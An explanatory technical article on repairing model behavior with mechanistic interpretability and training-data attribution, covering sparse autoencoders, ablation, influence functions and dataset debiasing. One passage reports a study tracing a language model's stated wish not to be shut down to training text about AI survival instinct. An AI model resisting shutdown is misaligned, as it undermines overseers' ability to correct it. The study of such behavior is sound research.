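# Mechanistic explanations and training-data attribution as guides to fixing model behavior

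## Two ways to trace an unwanted behavior, and what counts as a fix

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a neural network's behavior by its internal parts and how they interact. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to the behavior. To remove an unwanted behavior, engineers can use a mechanistic explanation to choose internal parts to switch off or rewrite, or use attribution to choose which data to change before training again. How much either method helps with the repair is not well settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on model internals, calls the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested".

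A simple case is a classifier that reads a professional biography and guesses the person's job. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering twenty-eight occupations. The classifier reads everything except the opening sentence, which names the job. In one made-up sample, Nancy graduated from Lehigh University and has experience in weight loss surgery and patient support, and the right answer is "nurse". Most nurses in the data are women, so a classifier that relies on "she" and "Nancy", words that have nothing to do with nursing, will often be right but will tend to miss male nurses.

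In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created the worst case of this problem by training a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. If the classifier then labels a female professor a nurse, we can ask which parts of the network carried her gender to the answer, and which training biographies led it to associate women with nursing.

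### Where a language model's behavior comes from

The classifier is built on a small language model, Pythia-70M. Language models learn their behavior through training rather than having it programmed by hand. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. After each batch of text, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to make the correct tokens slightly more likely.

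Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Many add direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Some also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a person or a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training reinforces whatever scores highly.

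An unwanted behavior can arise at any of these stages. If it came from pretraining, an engineer who searches the fine-tuning data may find nothing, or may find examples that look like the cause but are not.

### Looking for the parts

While a model processes a token, each layer holds a list of numbers called its activation. The individual numbers ("neurons") are hard to interpret because the same one often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions (patterns across many neurons) that each correspond to one concept, and they call these directions features.

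Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many directions as the activation has entries, and their SAEs left 1–15% of the variation in the activations unexplained. To work out what a feature represents, a researcher reads the passages where it is most active and checks which words become less likely when it is removed.

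A circuit is a small set of connected parts that together produce a behavior. Researchers find circuits by ablation, setting a part to zero or to its average value and observing what changes, or by estimating the same effect with less computation. In one test, the model had to choose "is" or "are" to match the subject. Fewer than 100 SAE-based parts accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the SAE's advantage, because some of those parts are remainders that the SAE leaves unexplained, which are much larger than a neuron.

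The biography classifier's circuit contained 67 features. The researchers examined all of them and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. Switching off those 55 features removed nearly all of the classifier's reliance on gender.

Ablation and steering can each serve as both a test and a repair. In steering, engineers add or subtract a direction in the activations while the model runs. A probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier that only detects a concept in the activations. It can find gender in a layer even if nothing downstream uses that information, so a probe's result alone is no reason to expect that intervening there will work.

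### Looking for the examples

Researchers use training-data attribution to study how a model would behave if its training set had been different. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains that doing this for each example would be prohibitively expensive for a large model. Researchers estimate the effect instead, as Anthropic's team did for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

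One test case was a model's stated wish not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared strings of words with the answer, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, the most influential passages were about survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs. Most of the influence came from a small fraction of the data, but no single passage contributed much.

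That last finding matters for repairs, because an engineer will usually have to change many examples at once. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores of single documents do not add up to the effect of the group. It also treats removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the mixture as distinct counterfactuals, so an estimate for one cannot be assumed to hold for another. An engineer can check an estimate by changing the examples that the method identified, retraining the model and measuring the behavior.

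Mechanistic explanations and training-data attribution examine different things but use similar methods. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats both as the problem of assigning credit for an output, and lists perturbation, gradients, and linear approximation of a complicated network as shared techniques. But Barez and colleagues note that data attribution credits a behavior entirely to the training data and leaves out the computation in between. They also describe a growing practice of combining the two, in which researchers analyze a model's internals to form a hypothesis about where a behavior came from, then search the training data to check it.

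### The repairs on offer

| Repair | What engineers do | In the biography classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate | Hold a part at zero or at its average | Switch off the gender features |
| Steer | Add or subtract a direction while the model runs | Subtract a "female" direction |
| Edit weights | Rewrite the weights at a chosen place | Change the weights that produce the gender features |
| Remove examples | Delete them and train again | No help: gender still predicts the label in whatever remains |
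| Relabel examples | Correct the answers and train again | Nothing to correct: every label is true |
| Reweight examples | Make some count for more, others for less | No female professor to count for more |
| Add examples | Supply what the data lacks and train again | Add female professors and male nurses |
| Change the reward | Score answers differently in reinforcement learning | Does not apply: the classifier learns from labels |

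Data attribution doesn't suit the biography case well. If an engineer used a perfect method to find which examples taught the link between women and nursing, it would have to return all of them. The real cause is the absence of female professors from the data, and no method can rank missing examples. The engineer could still notice that every nurse on the list is a woman and draw the right conclusion, but a simple count would have worked as well.

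Engineers can also alter the text of the examples. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies in their dataset. This narrowed the gap in the classifier's accuracy between men and women in the same job, but did not close it, because other words still indicated gender.

Attribution is much more likely to help when a limited set of bad examples causes the problem. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) cites early work that used attribution to find mislabeled examples and improve accuracy, and a robotics project that found harmful demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

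### Explaining a behavior and changing it

A correct explanation of a behavior can still be of little use for fixing it. Barez and colleagues say that even after researchers have identified a mechanism and confirmed by intervention that it causes a behavior, they may be unable to control the behavior reliably. One reason is the "hydra effect", in which other parts of the network compensate for the part that researchers disabled. Another is that an intervention that works in one model or setting may fail in another.

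Conversely, a repair can work even though the explanation behind it is wrong. An engineer might delete a set of documents because they all seem to be about one topic, when their source or a shared phrase caused the behavior. The behavior goes away, so the theory looks confirmed. Matlin and colleagues insist that a successful intervention does not confirm the explanation that motivated it.

Researchers disagree about how far to separate understanding a model from acting on that understanding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or reach some other practical goal. Orgad and colleagues separate insight from action, and count an insight as actionable if it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. This standard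 is demanding, because a team that finds gender features inside its classifier and then collects biographies of female professors might well have done the same after looking at a few errors.

A reasonable objection to judging explanations this way is that nobody yet knows which basic research will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and do not require every study to produce a fix. But for someone with a misbehaving model, the relevant comparison is with what a competent engineer could have achieved without the explanation, by prompting or ordinary fine-tuning, for the same money.

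### Measuring a repair

The fix rate is the share of a model's unwanted behavior that a repair removes. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false claim in 40 of 100 test conversations before a repair and in 10 of 100 after it. The failure rate fell by 30 percentage points, but the fix rate is 75% because the repair removed 30 of the 40 failures.

If a rarer fault goes from 4 in 100 conversations to 1 in 100, the fix rate is again 75%, but the drop is only 3 percentage points. A reader who sees only the fix rate will think this repair as impressive as the first, even though a difference of 3 conversations in a hundred could easily be luck. But the drop in points alone would lead readers to dismiss a repair that may have removed most of a dangerous behavior. It is best to report the rates before and after, because readers can work out both figures from them.

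Some measures also have a floor above zero. Suppose a classifier's answers match gender 90% of the time before a repair and 60% after. Dividing the 30-point drop by the original 90 gives a fix rate of one third. But with two equally common genders, random answers would match 50% of the time, so the repair has removed 30 of the 40 points above chance, or three quarters.

Side effects need to be measured along with the fix rate, since a model that answered no prompts would have no unwanted behavior. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic text in a small language model. Removing the 10% of documents that attribution ranked highest cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing 50% cut it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and 13% worse on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test. Barez and colleagues cite a less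 obvious side effect from a study in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data could increase how much the model memorized about the people who remained. Matlin and colleagues recommend that developers set limits on such damage in advance, so that they don't accept an unacceptable loss elsewhere in exchange for improving the target behavior.

A repair is robust to rephrasing if it still works when the wording changes. A model may stop giving a bad answer to the tested question but still give it to a paraphrase, or to the same question in the tenth turn of a conversation. Data repairs can also appear to work by chance. Two training runs on identical data can produce different models, so one retrained model that behaves better is weak evidence that the deleted examples caused the bad behavior.

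Relearning is the return of the behavior after a little further training. Barez and colleagues describe researchers' argument that safety fine-tuning often suppresses a model's capabilities without removing them, and that later fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can bring them back. Engineers test for relearning by training the repaired model briefly and measuring the behavior again. Relearning matters most for models whose weights are public, because their makers can't control later training. For these models, ablation and steering at run time are even weaker fixes, because they don't change the weights and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the intervention.

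Comparisons that leave out the work of finding an explanation understate how much a fix requires. Switching off a feature takes moments once someone has found it, but Marks and colleagues acknowledge that training the SAEs takes a large one-time amount of compute, and a person also had to read those 67 features. According to *Traceprop* (2026), standard data attribution methods need one or two extra passes over the whole training set before anyone can run a query, which often takes more compute than the fine-tuning run under investigation, and retraining the model adds to that.

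Access is also a constraint, and often the deciding one. Most methods that work on internals need the model's weights, which the makers of leading commercial models seldom release. Attribution usually needs even more. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes that it typically requires the model's configuration and training details, which developers have and outsiders generally do not. Acting on the result then requires the training data and the means to retrain the model. An outside researcher with an open-weight model can therefore often ablate and steer it, but can seldom repair the original data.

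### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can establish what a method's score estimates and under which assumptions. This is enough to rule out some uses. For example, a score that estimates the effect of giving one training example slightly less weight is not guaranteed to predict the effect of deleting half the dataset. Theory cannot show that the assumptions hold in a real network, or that a repair based on the score will work.

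In a controlled experiment, researchers plant the fault, as Marks and colleagues did by leaving out the female professors. Because they know the true cause, they can check the explanation as well as the repair, which is rarely possible elsewhere. But these experiments are less realistic, because a planted fault tends to be cleaner than an accidental one. Orgad and colleagues also warn that much of this research uses simplified tasks and small models.

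Benchmarks run many methods on the same tasks. They are useful here mainly because they can compare interpretability methods with low-effort alternatives, such as prompting and fine-tuning, as well as with each other. A benchmark can show that one repair beats another on average over its tasks, but usually not whether it did better because the explanation behind it was right.

In a retraining study, developers test a data explanation by removing the examples thought to cause the behavior and training the model again. If the behavior fades, but persists when they instead remove an equal number of examples at random, then the suspected examples mattered. This is about the best evidence available for a claim about data. It doesn't show why the examples mattered, or whether removing them would help in another model or at another stage of training.

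Case reports come from developers who found and fixed a problem in a model that people were using. They show that a method can work at full scale and under deadline, which small experiments cannot show. But developers choose which cases to publish, often change several things at once, and rarely have a second team try to fix the same problem without the explanation, so it is hard to know whether they needed the explanation to find the fix.

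## What each method computes, and what its formula can promise

Engineers seldom have the compute to ablate every part of a large model or retrain it without each example, so they rank parts or examples by a score from a formula and look closely at the top few. A repair therefore often depends on what that score estimates and how accurately.

### The effect of switching off a part

The basic quantity behind a mechanistic explanation is the indirect effect of an internal part:

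m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

Here x is the input, m is a number that measures the behavior, and a is the part's activation on x. The notation do(a = a′) means running the model on x, overwriting a with another value a′, and recomputing everything downstream. In an example from Marks and colleagues, x is "The teacher" and m is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". They overwrite a neuron's activation with the one it has on "The teachers". If m rises a lot, that neuron matters to the choice of verb. In an ablation, a′ is zero or the part's average activation.

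Each indirect effect requires its own run of the model, which adds up quickly with many thousands of features and many inputs. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all of them together:

∇ₐm · (a′ − a)

The gradient ∇ₐm is the slope of m with respect to a, so the formula multiplies the slope by the size of the change. Two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass (which computes all the slopes) are enough to apply it to every part at once. The result is a first-order estimate, which treats m as a straight line in a. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most SAE features but too low in the model's earliest layers. They switched to averaging the slope at ten points between a and a′, which takes more compute but is more accurate in those layers.

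### The effect of leaving out an example

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, where they measured how much a single data point could change an estimate. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper behind Anthropic's shutdown example, derives them for language models.

Let θ stand for all the model's weights, and let the loss ℓ(z, θ) measure how badly the model predicts training example z. The goal of training is to find the weights θ* with the lowest average loss over all N examples. Suppose we add ε times one example's loss to this average. Ordinary training has ε = 0, and setting ε = −1/N is the same as deleting the example.

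At the minimum, the average loss has zero slope. If ε changes slightly, the weights have to move until the slope is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss: in a steep valley a small step is enough, and in a flat one it takes a long step. Solving for that step and multiplying by its effect on the behavior gives the influence of z:

−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

It is easiest to read this from right to left:

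- ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on z, the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise that loss fastest.
- H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss for every pair of weights. It records the curvature.
- H⁻¹, its inverse, converts the push from the example into the distance the weights travel.
- φ is the behavior of interest, expressed as a number, such as the log probability of a particular answer. ∇φ is its gradient, and the ᵀ means to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.
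- The minus sign is there because extra weight on z moves the weights toward a lower loss on z.

All the gradients come from the finished model. To predict the effect of deleting the example, multiply the influence by −1/N.

### Making the formula affordable

For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. An older method avoids building H by repeating a cheaper calculation, but it often needs thousands of repetitions, each at least as expensive as computing a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead, which was about as accurate and much faster. It simplifies H in four steps:

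1. Replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as a straight-line function of its weights. This matrix never has negative curvature. Adding a small constant λ along its diagonal, called damping, guarantees that an inverse exists.
2. Ignore the curvature between different layers, which leaves one block per layer.
3. Within each layer, assume that the activations coming in are independent of the gradients coming back. The block then splits into two much smaller matrices that a computer can invert separately.
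4. Keep the main directions of those two matrices, but measure the curvature along each direction again from data.

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) found that better approximations of H consistently gave better scores in small networks trained to recognize 1,797 images of handwritten digits. Most of the error came from the wrong curvature values that the fourth step corrects. The improvement wasn't guaranteed, since the derivation rests on other assumptions that may matter more. These results may not carry over to language models, where Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, saw no clear benefit from the correction and left it out.

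The shortcut that takes the least compute is to drop H and compare the gradients directly, using ∇φᵀ∇ℓ or their cosine similarity. This measures whether a training step on z pushes the weights in a direction that also changes the behavior. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used both scores to filter the data for models that learn harmful behavior from bad advice. After retraining, EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient similarity.

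### Predicting from the list of examples

A datamodel starts from the result that an engineer wants to predict. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, define a linear datamodel as a sum of coefficients:

f(D) ≈ Σ τᵢ, over every example i in D

D is the set of examples used for training, f(D) is the resulting model's output on one test case, and τᵢ is the contribution of example i. Researchers can fit the coefficients τᵢ directly by training many models on random subsets of the data and running a regression, but this takes far too much compute for a large model.

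TRAK estimates the same coefficients from gradients. The researcher trains a model, computes the gradient of its output on each example, and compresses each gradient into a short list of numbers g by random projection. The coefficient is then

g(z)ᵀ (Σ g gᵀ)⁻¹ g(zᵢ)

times a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident of the correct answer. The sum in the middle runs over all the training examples and does the job that H does in an influence function. Because one model's scores are noisy, Jain and colleagues follow the original recipe and average over 100 models, each trained on half the data.

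The scores for parts and for examples have much the same form. Both usually estimate a counterfactual by following a slope:

| | Internal part | Training example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What if this part were off while the model runs? | What if this example had been absent from training? |
| Exact test | Run the model again with the part overwritten | Train again without the example |
| First-order estimate | ∇ₐm · (a′ − a) | (1/N) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ |
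| Estimate for a group | Add up the parts' scores | Add up the examples' scores |

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* describes COAR, a close counterpart of datamodels for a model's internal parts. COAR gives each part a score and predicts the effect of ablating a set of parts by adding up their scores.

The biggest practical difference between the two methods is how long it takes to check their estimates exactly. An engineer can ablate the top hundred model parts in minutes, so a bad first-order estimate does little lasting harm. Checking the top hundred training examples one by one would take a hundred training runs.

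### Two small calculations

Suppose a model is a single number θ, the loss is the squared error (θ − z)², and the training values z are 0, 0, 0 and 4. The best fit is the average, 1. If we delete the 4 and refit, the best fit becomes 0.

The gradient of the loss on the 4 is 2 × (1 − 4) = −6, and the curvature H is 2. The influence on θ is therefore −(−6)/2 = 3. Multiplying by −1/4 for deletion gives a change of −0.75, so the formula predicts a new fit of 0.25. Refitting to the remaining points, 0, 0 and 0, gives 0.

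The estimate has the right direction but is a quarter smaller than the true change, because deleting the 4 also removes its contribution to the curvature H, which the formula holds fixed. With N values, the shortfall in this kind of problem is 1/N of the true change, so it hardly matters when deleting one example from a million.

The effect of deleting a group of training examples can differ greatly from the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. For example, if a model fits the mean of 0, 0, 0 and 4, the fit is 1. Deleting one zero raises it to 1.33. Three such rises would bring it to 2, but deleting all three zeros raises it to 4. The single-deletion effects here are exact, so better estimates of them would not have helped.

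For the second calculation, let a network's output be max(a, b), the larger of two parts, with a = 2 and b = 1.9. Near this point the output equals a, so its slope with respect to a is 1. Attribution patching therefore predicts that setting a to zero will lower the output by 2. The real drop is 0.1, because the output then equals b.

Averaging the slope over many points would correct the arithmetic. The slope is 1 for the first twentieth of the way from 2 down to 0, and 0 after that, so the average gives the right answer, 0.1. That answer is still misleading, because ablating a alone removes 5% of the output and ablating b alone removes nothing, but ablating both removes everything. An engineer who tests parts one at a time, however accurately, would conclude that neither matters much. The hydra effect is the same problem on a larger scale.

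Training data can be redundant too. If a hundred documents state the same fact, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that influence functions may miss redundancy in which deletions have no measurable effect until the whole group is gone.

Some methods account for interactions. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the contribution of an example or model part over every combination of the others. With n examples there are 2ⁿ combinations, so researchers can only approximate the values. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for the joint effect of examples on the target behavior. On six pairs of datasets and models, it predicted the effects of removing groups of examples and retraining much more accurately than earlier influence-based methods did.

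### When the network is not at a minimum

The derivation of the influence function assumes that there is a single best set of weights and that training has found it. A large network usually has many equally good sets of weights, so H may have no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money and avoid overfitting. The curvature may then be negative in some directions, and it is no longer clear what the formula means.

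Damping and the Gauss–Newton replacement make the calculation possible again, but they change what it computes. Grosse and colleagues explain that the result approximates the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to change its loss on one example, with a penalty for moving the weights, or the outputs on other examples, far from their current values. Someone planning to delete data wants to know instead how a model that never saw the data would behave.

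The answer to the nudging question could differ greatly from the result of retraining if an example mattered early in training. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit. They checked their estimates against the nudging question but left open how well it approximates retraining.

Retraining on the same data can produce different models, because the result depends on random starting weights and data order. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution should target the whole distribution of models that training could produce. In a small regression problem, they found a training point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made the retrained models disagree much more. A score that measures only the average effect would miss this point, though an engineer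 would want to know that removing it makes the result of retraining less predictable.

The same paper partly justifies influence functions by proving that, under certain assumptions, a more faithful method called unrolled differentiation converges to them as training gets longer. The proof doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum. Unrolled differentiation follows the actual training run to calculate how a change in one example's weight would have carried through each later step to the final model.

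*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes this derivative exactly. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with methods that need less compute by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, and retraining it 400 times. For 50 test passages, the paper measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual results, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. MAGIC scored 0.983. SOURCE, which approximates the training run in a few segments, scored 0.387, EK-FAC scored 0.257, and TrackStar, which works with compressed gradients, scored 0.184.

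All of these predictions are sums of single-example scores. Since MAGIC's predictions were so accurate, adding up scores can't have been the main problem in this test. Most of EK-FAC's error seems to have come from estimating the effect of each example.

MAGIC predicts a rerun with the same starting weights and data order, so an engineer who retrains from a new random start should expect a worse match. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) finds that the method's validity depends on the training recipe, because the result of training must vary smoothly with the weight given to each training example. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), MAGIC also needs a separate backward pass through the entire training run for every prediction under study. Quirke and colleagues note that when the makers of an open-weight model publish only its final weights, MAGIC can trace an engineer's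 own fine-tuning but not the original training.

Even an exact derivative is still a derivative. The 0.25 in the least-squares example came from an exact influence function.

### The dispute over large models

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known criticism of these methods. Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, then checked whether influence functions traced a harmful answer back to the harmful examples. When half the data was harmful, the top-ranked example for Llama 2 was harmful at least 92% of the time. When 8% was harmful, the rate fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, depending on the approximation.

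A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal activations on the two texts, scored 97.7% in the harder case, but its top 20 contained only about half of the 20 harmful examples.

Li and colleagues gave three reasons for the failure. The first was approximation error. With damping, the inverse of H becomes so close to a multiple of the identity matrix that the elaborate methods reduce to comparing gradients. The second was that it is hard to know when fine-tuning has converged. The third, which they considered the most fundamental, was that changes in weights need not track changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful data moved Llama 2's weights the same distance, but attacks on the model succeeded 0.5% of the time after fine-tuning on the harmless data and 91% of the time after fine-tuning on the harmful data.

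The third argument is weaker than it looks. An influence function scores an example by multiplying the weight shift it causes by ∇φ, so two shifts of equal length can have very different predicted effects on the behavior.

Later work has answered much of the rest. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) points out that Li and colleagues used default settings that average the scores over all layers, and argues that choosing the right layers can make influence functions considerably more accurate. The digit experiments of Hong and colleagues and the retraining results for MAGIC both suggest that approximation error is a real problem that better methods can reduce. The observation about gradients seems right, since Paulo and colleagues also found little difference between EK-FAC and plain gradient similarity. In their retraining tests, though, both scores picked out examples that mattered.

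Li and colleagues also mostly assumed that harmful examples must be the influential ones. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this kind of assumption directly. They removed every sentence that showed a certain grammatical pattern or stated a certain fact, trained models with and without those sentences, and kept only the test cases that the model got right when the sentences were in its training data and wrong when they were missing. They then checked whether the ten highest-scoring sentences for each case came from the removed set.

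On average, the scores favored the right sentences, but how strongly varied by grammatical topic. In the largest models, up to 86% of the top ten sentences were right for phrases like "there are few", up to 51% for word order in questions, and at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For reflexives, an ordinary keyword search got 100%.

Facts were harder, and at best 35% of the top ten were right. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, such a sentence might mention Paris but not France. These sentences may well have helped the model learn, so this doesn't show that the scores were wrong. But someone who reads the list to find out where a fact came from could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

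When the supporting sentences were deleted, the Wikipedia model's accuracy on facts that its data supported also fell only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model could get most of the facts it knew right without their most obvious sources.

### What follows for a repair

The choice of m or φ matters as much as the formula. If φ is the log probability of a bad answer, the top examples may be ones that taught the model the answer's language, topic or format. Sindlinger and colleagues handled this by subtracting the score for an incorrect sentence from the score for a nearly identical correct one. For reflexives, scoring the correct sentence alone did not find the right examples. An engineer can likewise contrast the bad answer with a good one, or use Concept Influence, which replaces the output with a direction inside the model.

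Acting on a high score still may not be the best repair. For an internal part, a high score means only that overwriting the part would change m on the inputs tested. The part may also do other things, and a change somewhere else may work better. In experiments on stored facts, knowing which layer held a fact did not help predict where an edit would succeed.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a related result about scores for pieces of the input, such as words or pixels. For a common family of methods, two models can have identical scores but respond completely differently when the input changes. A positive score doesn't guarantee that increasing that piece of the input will increase the output. The theorem does not cover a model's internal parts, but the averaged slopes that Marks and colleagues used come from the same family, so there is good reason to run the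 actual ablation before relying on the estimate. The engineer should ablate the whole set together as well as each part alone, because one part can compensate for the loss of another.

The score is a reasonable guide to which training examples to look at first, but it doesn't reliably show how many to delete. Because it describes only one behavior, an engineer can compute a second score before deleting anything, for an ability the model should keep, such as answering ordinary questions accurately, and spare the examples that rank high on both.

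No score can show which examples are wrong. In the least-squares calculation, the 4 has by far the largest influence, and deleting it brings the fit to 0. That is the right repair if someone mistyped the 4. The influence scores would be the same if the three zeros came from a broken sensor, but then the right repair would be to delete the zeros and keep the 4.

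## Controlled experiments on biased classifiers

Classifiers with a known bias are useful for testing repairs because researchers know which signal the classifier should use and which it should ignore. The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the group it most often gets wrong. When the task is to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, the groups are male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. A classifier that relies on gender can have good average accuracy and still misclassify most female professors.

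### Switching off the gender features

Marks and colleagues built their biography classifier by averaging Pythia-70M's next-to-last-layer activations over all the tokens in each biography, then fitting a linear classifier to those averages. They left the language model unchanged. On a test set with equal numbers from all four groups, the classifier named the right job 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 24.4%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

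They call their repair SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much setting each SAE feature to zero would change the classifier's confidence in the correct label, using only the biased training biographies. Keep the features with the largest effects. Here that gave the circuit of 67 features.
2. Look at what each feature responds to in a general collection of text, and judge whether it has anything to do with the job.
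3. Ablate the irrelevant features every time the model runs.
4. Optionally, fit the linear classifier again to the same biased biographies, with those features still off.

One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so the researchers switched it off. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. They did this without gender labels or further biographies from the dataset.

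Ablation alone raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%, and the classifier's answers matched gender 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Refitting the classifier raised worst-group accuracy to 89.0%. A classifier trained on balanced data (the "oracle") reached 91.9%.

Retraining the classifier on the same biased data helps because the gender features are now off. Words about the job are the best clue left, so the classifier learns to give them more weight.

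Marks and colleagues also tested whether SAE features were necessary. They tried to run SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they used the balanced data, including its gender labels, to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Ablating those neurons raised worst-group accuracy to only 41.5%, even though this method used information that SHIFT did not have. The comparison slightly disadvantages the neuron method, since a concept usually spreads over many neurons and 55 may be too few.

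In a similar test, the researchers used the same labels to pick 55 features from the circuit. Average accuracy was 88.5%, the same as when a person chose the features by reading them, but worst-group accuracy was 62.9%, which is 13 points lower. One possible reason is that a feature can help predict gender while also carrying useful information about the job. Because the test used a single classifier, some of the gap could also be due to chance.

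### Removing the examples that hurt

Jain and colleagues approached the problem from the data side with D3M (Data Debiasing with Datamodels). They tested it on four datasets, three of them made of images:

- Waterbirds: the classifier must tell landbirds from waterbirds, but most landbirds appear over land and most waterbirds over water.
- CelebA-Blond: it must say whether a person in a photo is blond, and 94% of the blond people are women.
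- CelebA-Age: it must say whether a person is young or old, and young women and old men outnumber the other two groups four to one.
- MultiNLI: given two sentences, it must say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "not" are more common in the contradictions.

D3M needs a small validation set in which someone has labeled each example's group. It starts from TRAK scores, which estimate how much each training example helps or hurts the classifier on each validation example. Averaging the scores within a group g gives τ(g)ᵢ, the effect of training example i on that group. The next step combines the groups into one "group alignment score":

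Aᵢ = Σ w(g) · τ(g)ᵢ, over every group g

The weight w(g) is exp(ℓ(g)) divided by its sum over all groups, where ℓ(g) is the classifier's current loss on group g. Groups with higher loss therefore get more weight. The last step is to remove every training example with a negative score and retrain the classifier.

Suppose a classifier has a loss of 1.5 on landbirds over water and 0.5 on landbirds over land, and D3M weights the two groups 0.73 and 0.27. If a training photo has an effect of −0.2 on the first group and +0.3 on the second, its score is 0.73 × (−0.2) + 0.27 × 0.3, or about −0.07. D3M removes the photo because its score is negative, even though a plain average of the two effects would be positive.

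Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.9% to 87.2% on Waterbirds and from 45.9% to 90.0% on CelebA-Blond. The gains were smaller on CelebA-Age (56.7% to 75.6%) and MultiNLI (67.2% to 76.0%). Average accuracy across groups rose on all four datasets, so the repair did not simply move errors from one group to another.

The obvious alternative to D3M is to show the classifier each group equally often, which requires a group label for every training example. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, this balancing method scored 88.4% on CelebA-Blond, 1.6 points below D3M, and tied with D3M on CelebA-Age. D3M was 6 to 8 points better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. An engineer who already has group labels for all the training data might reasonably try balancing first.

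D3M's clearest advantage over balancing by deletion is that it removes less data. Balancing the groups in CelebA-Age means deleting 30,000 of the 50,000 training photos, and worst-group accuracy reached only 68.5% after that. D3M reached 75.6% and deleted less than half as many photos. Removing every example with a negative score deleted slightly more than the best number.

Jain and colleagues then looked at what D3M had removed. Photos of "young" people with gray hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows or stubble had particularly bad scores. Many were mislabeled, including gray-haired people marked as young and blond. Engineers can act directly on this kind of explanation, so the researchers tried deleting all photos in the five worst categories. This raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, achieving about 60% of D3M's gain. The verbal description was therefore useful, but it lost much of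 the information in the scores.

### Finding the neglected group without labels

Often nobody has labeled the groups, or even knows what they are. No method can solve this problem in general, because for any imperfect classifier we could define a group as exactly the examples it gets wrong, and its accuracy on that group would be zero. But the examples within the groups people care about usually have something in common.

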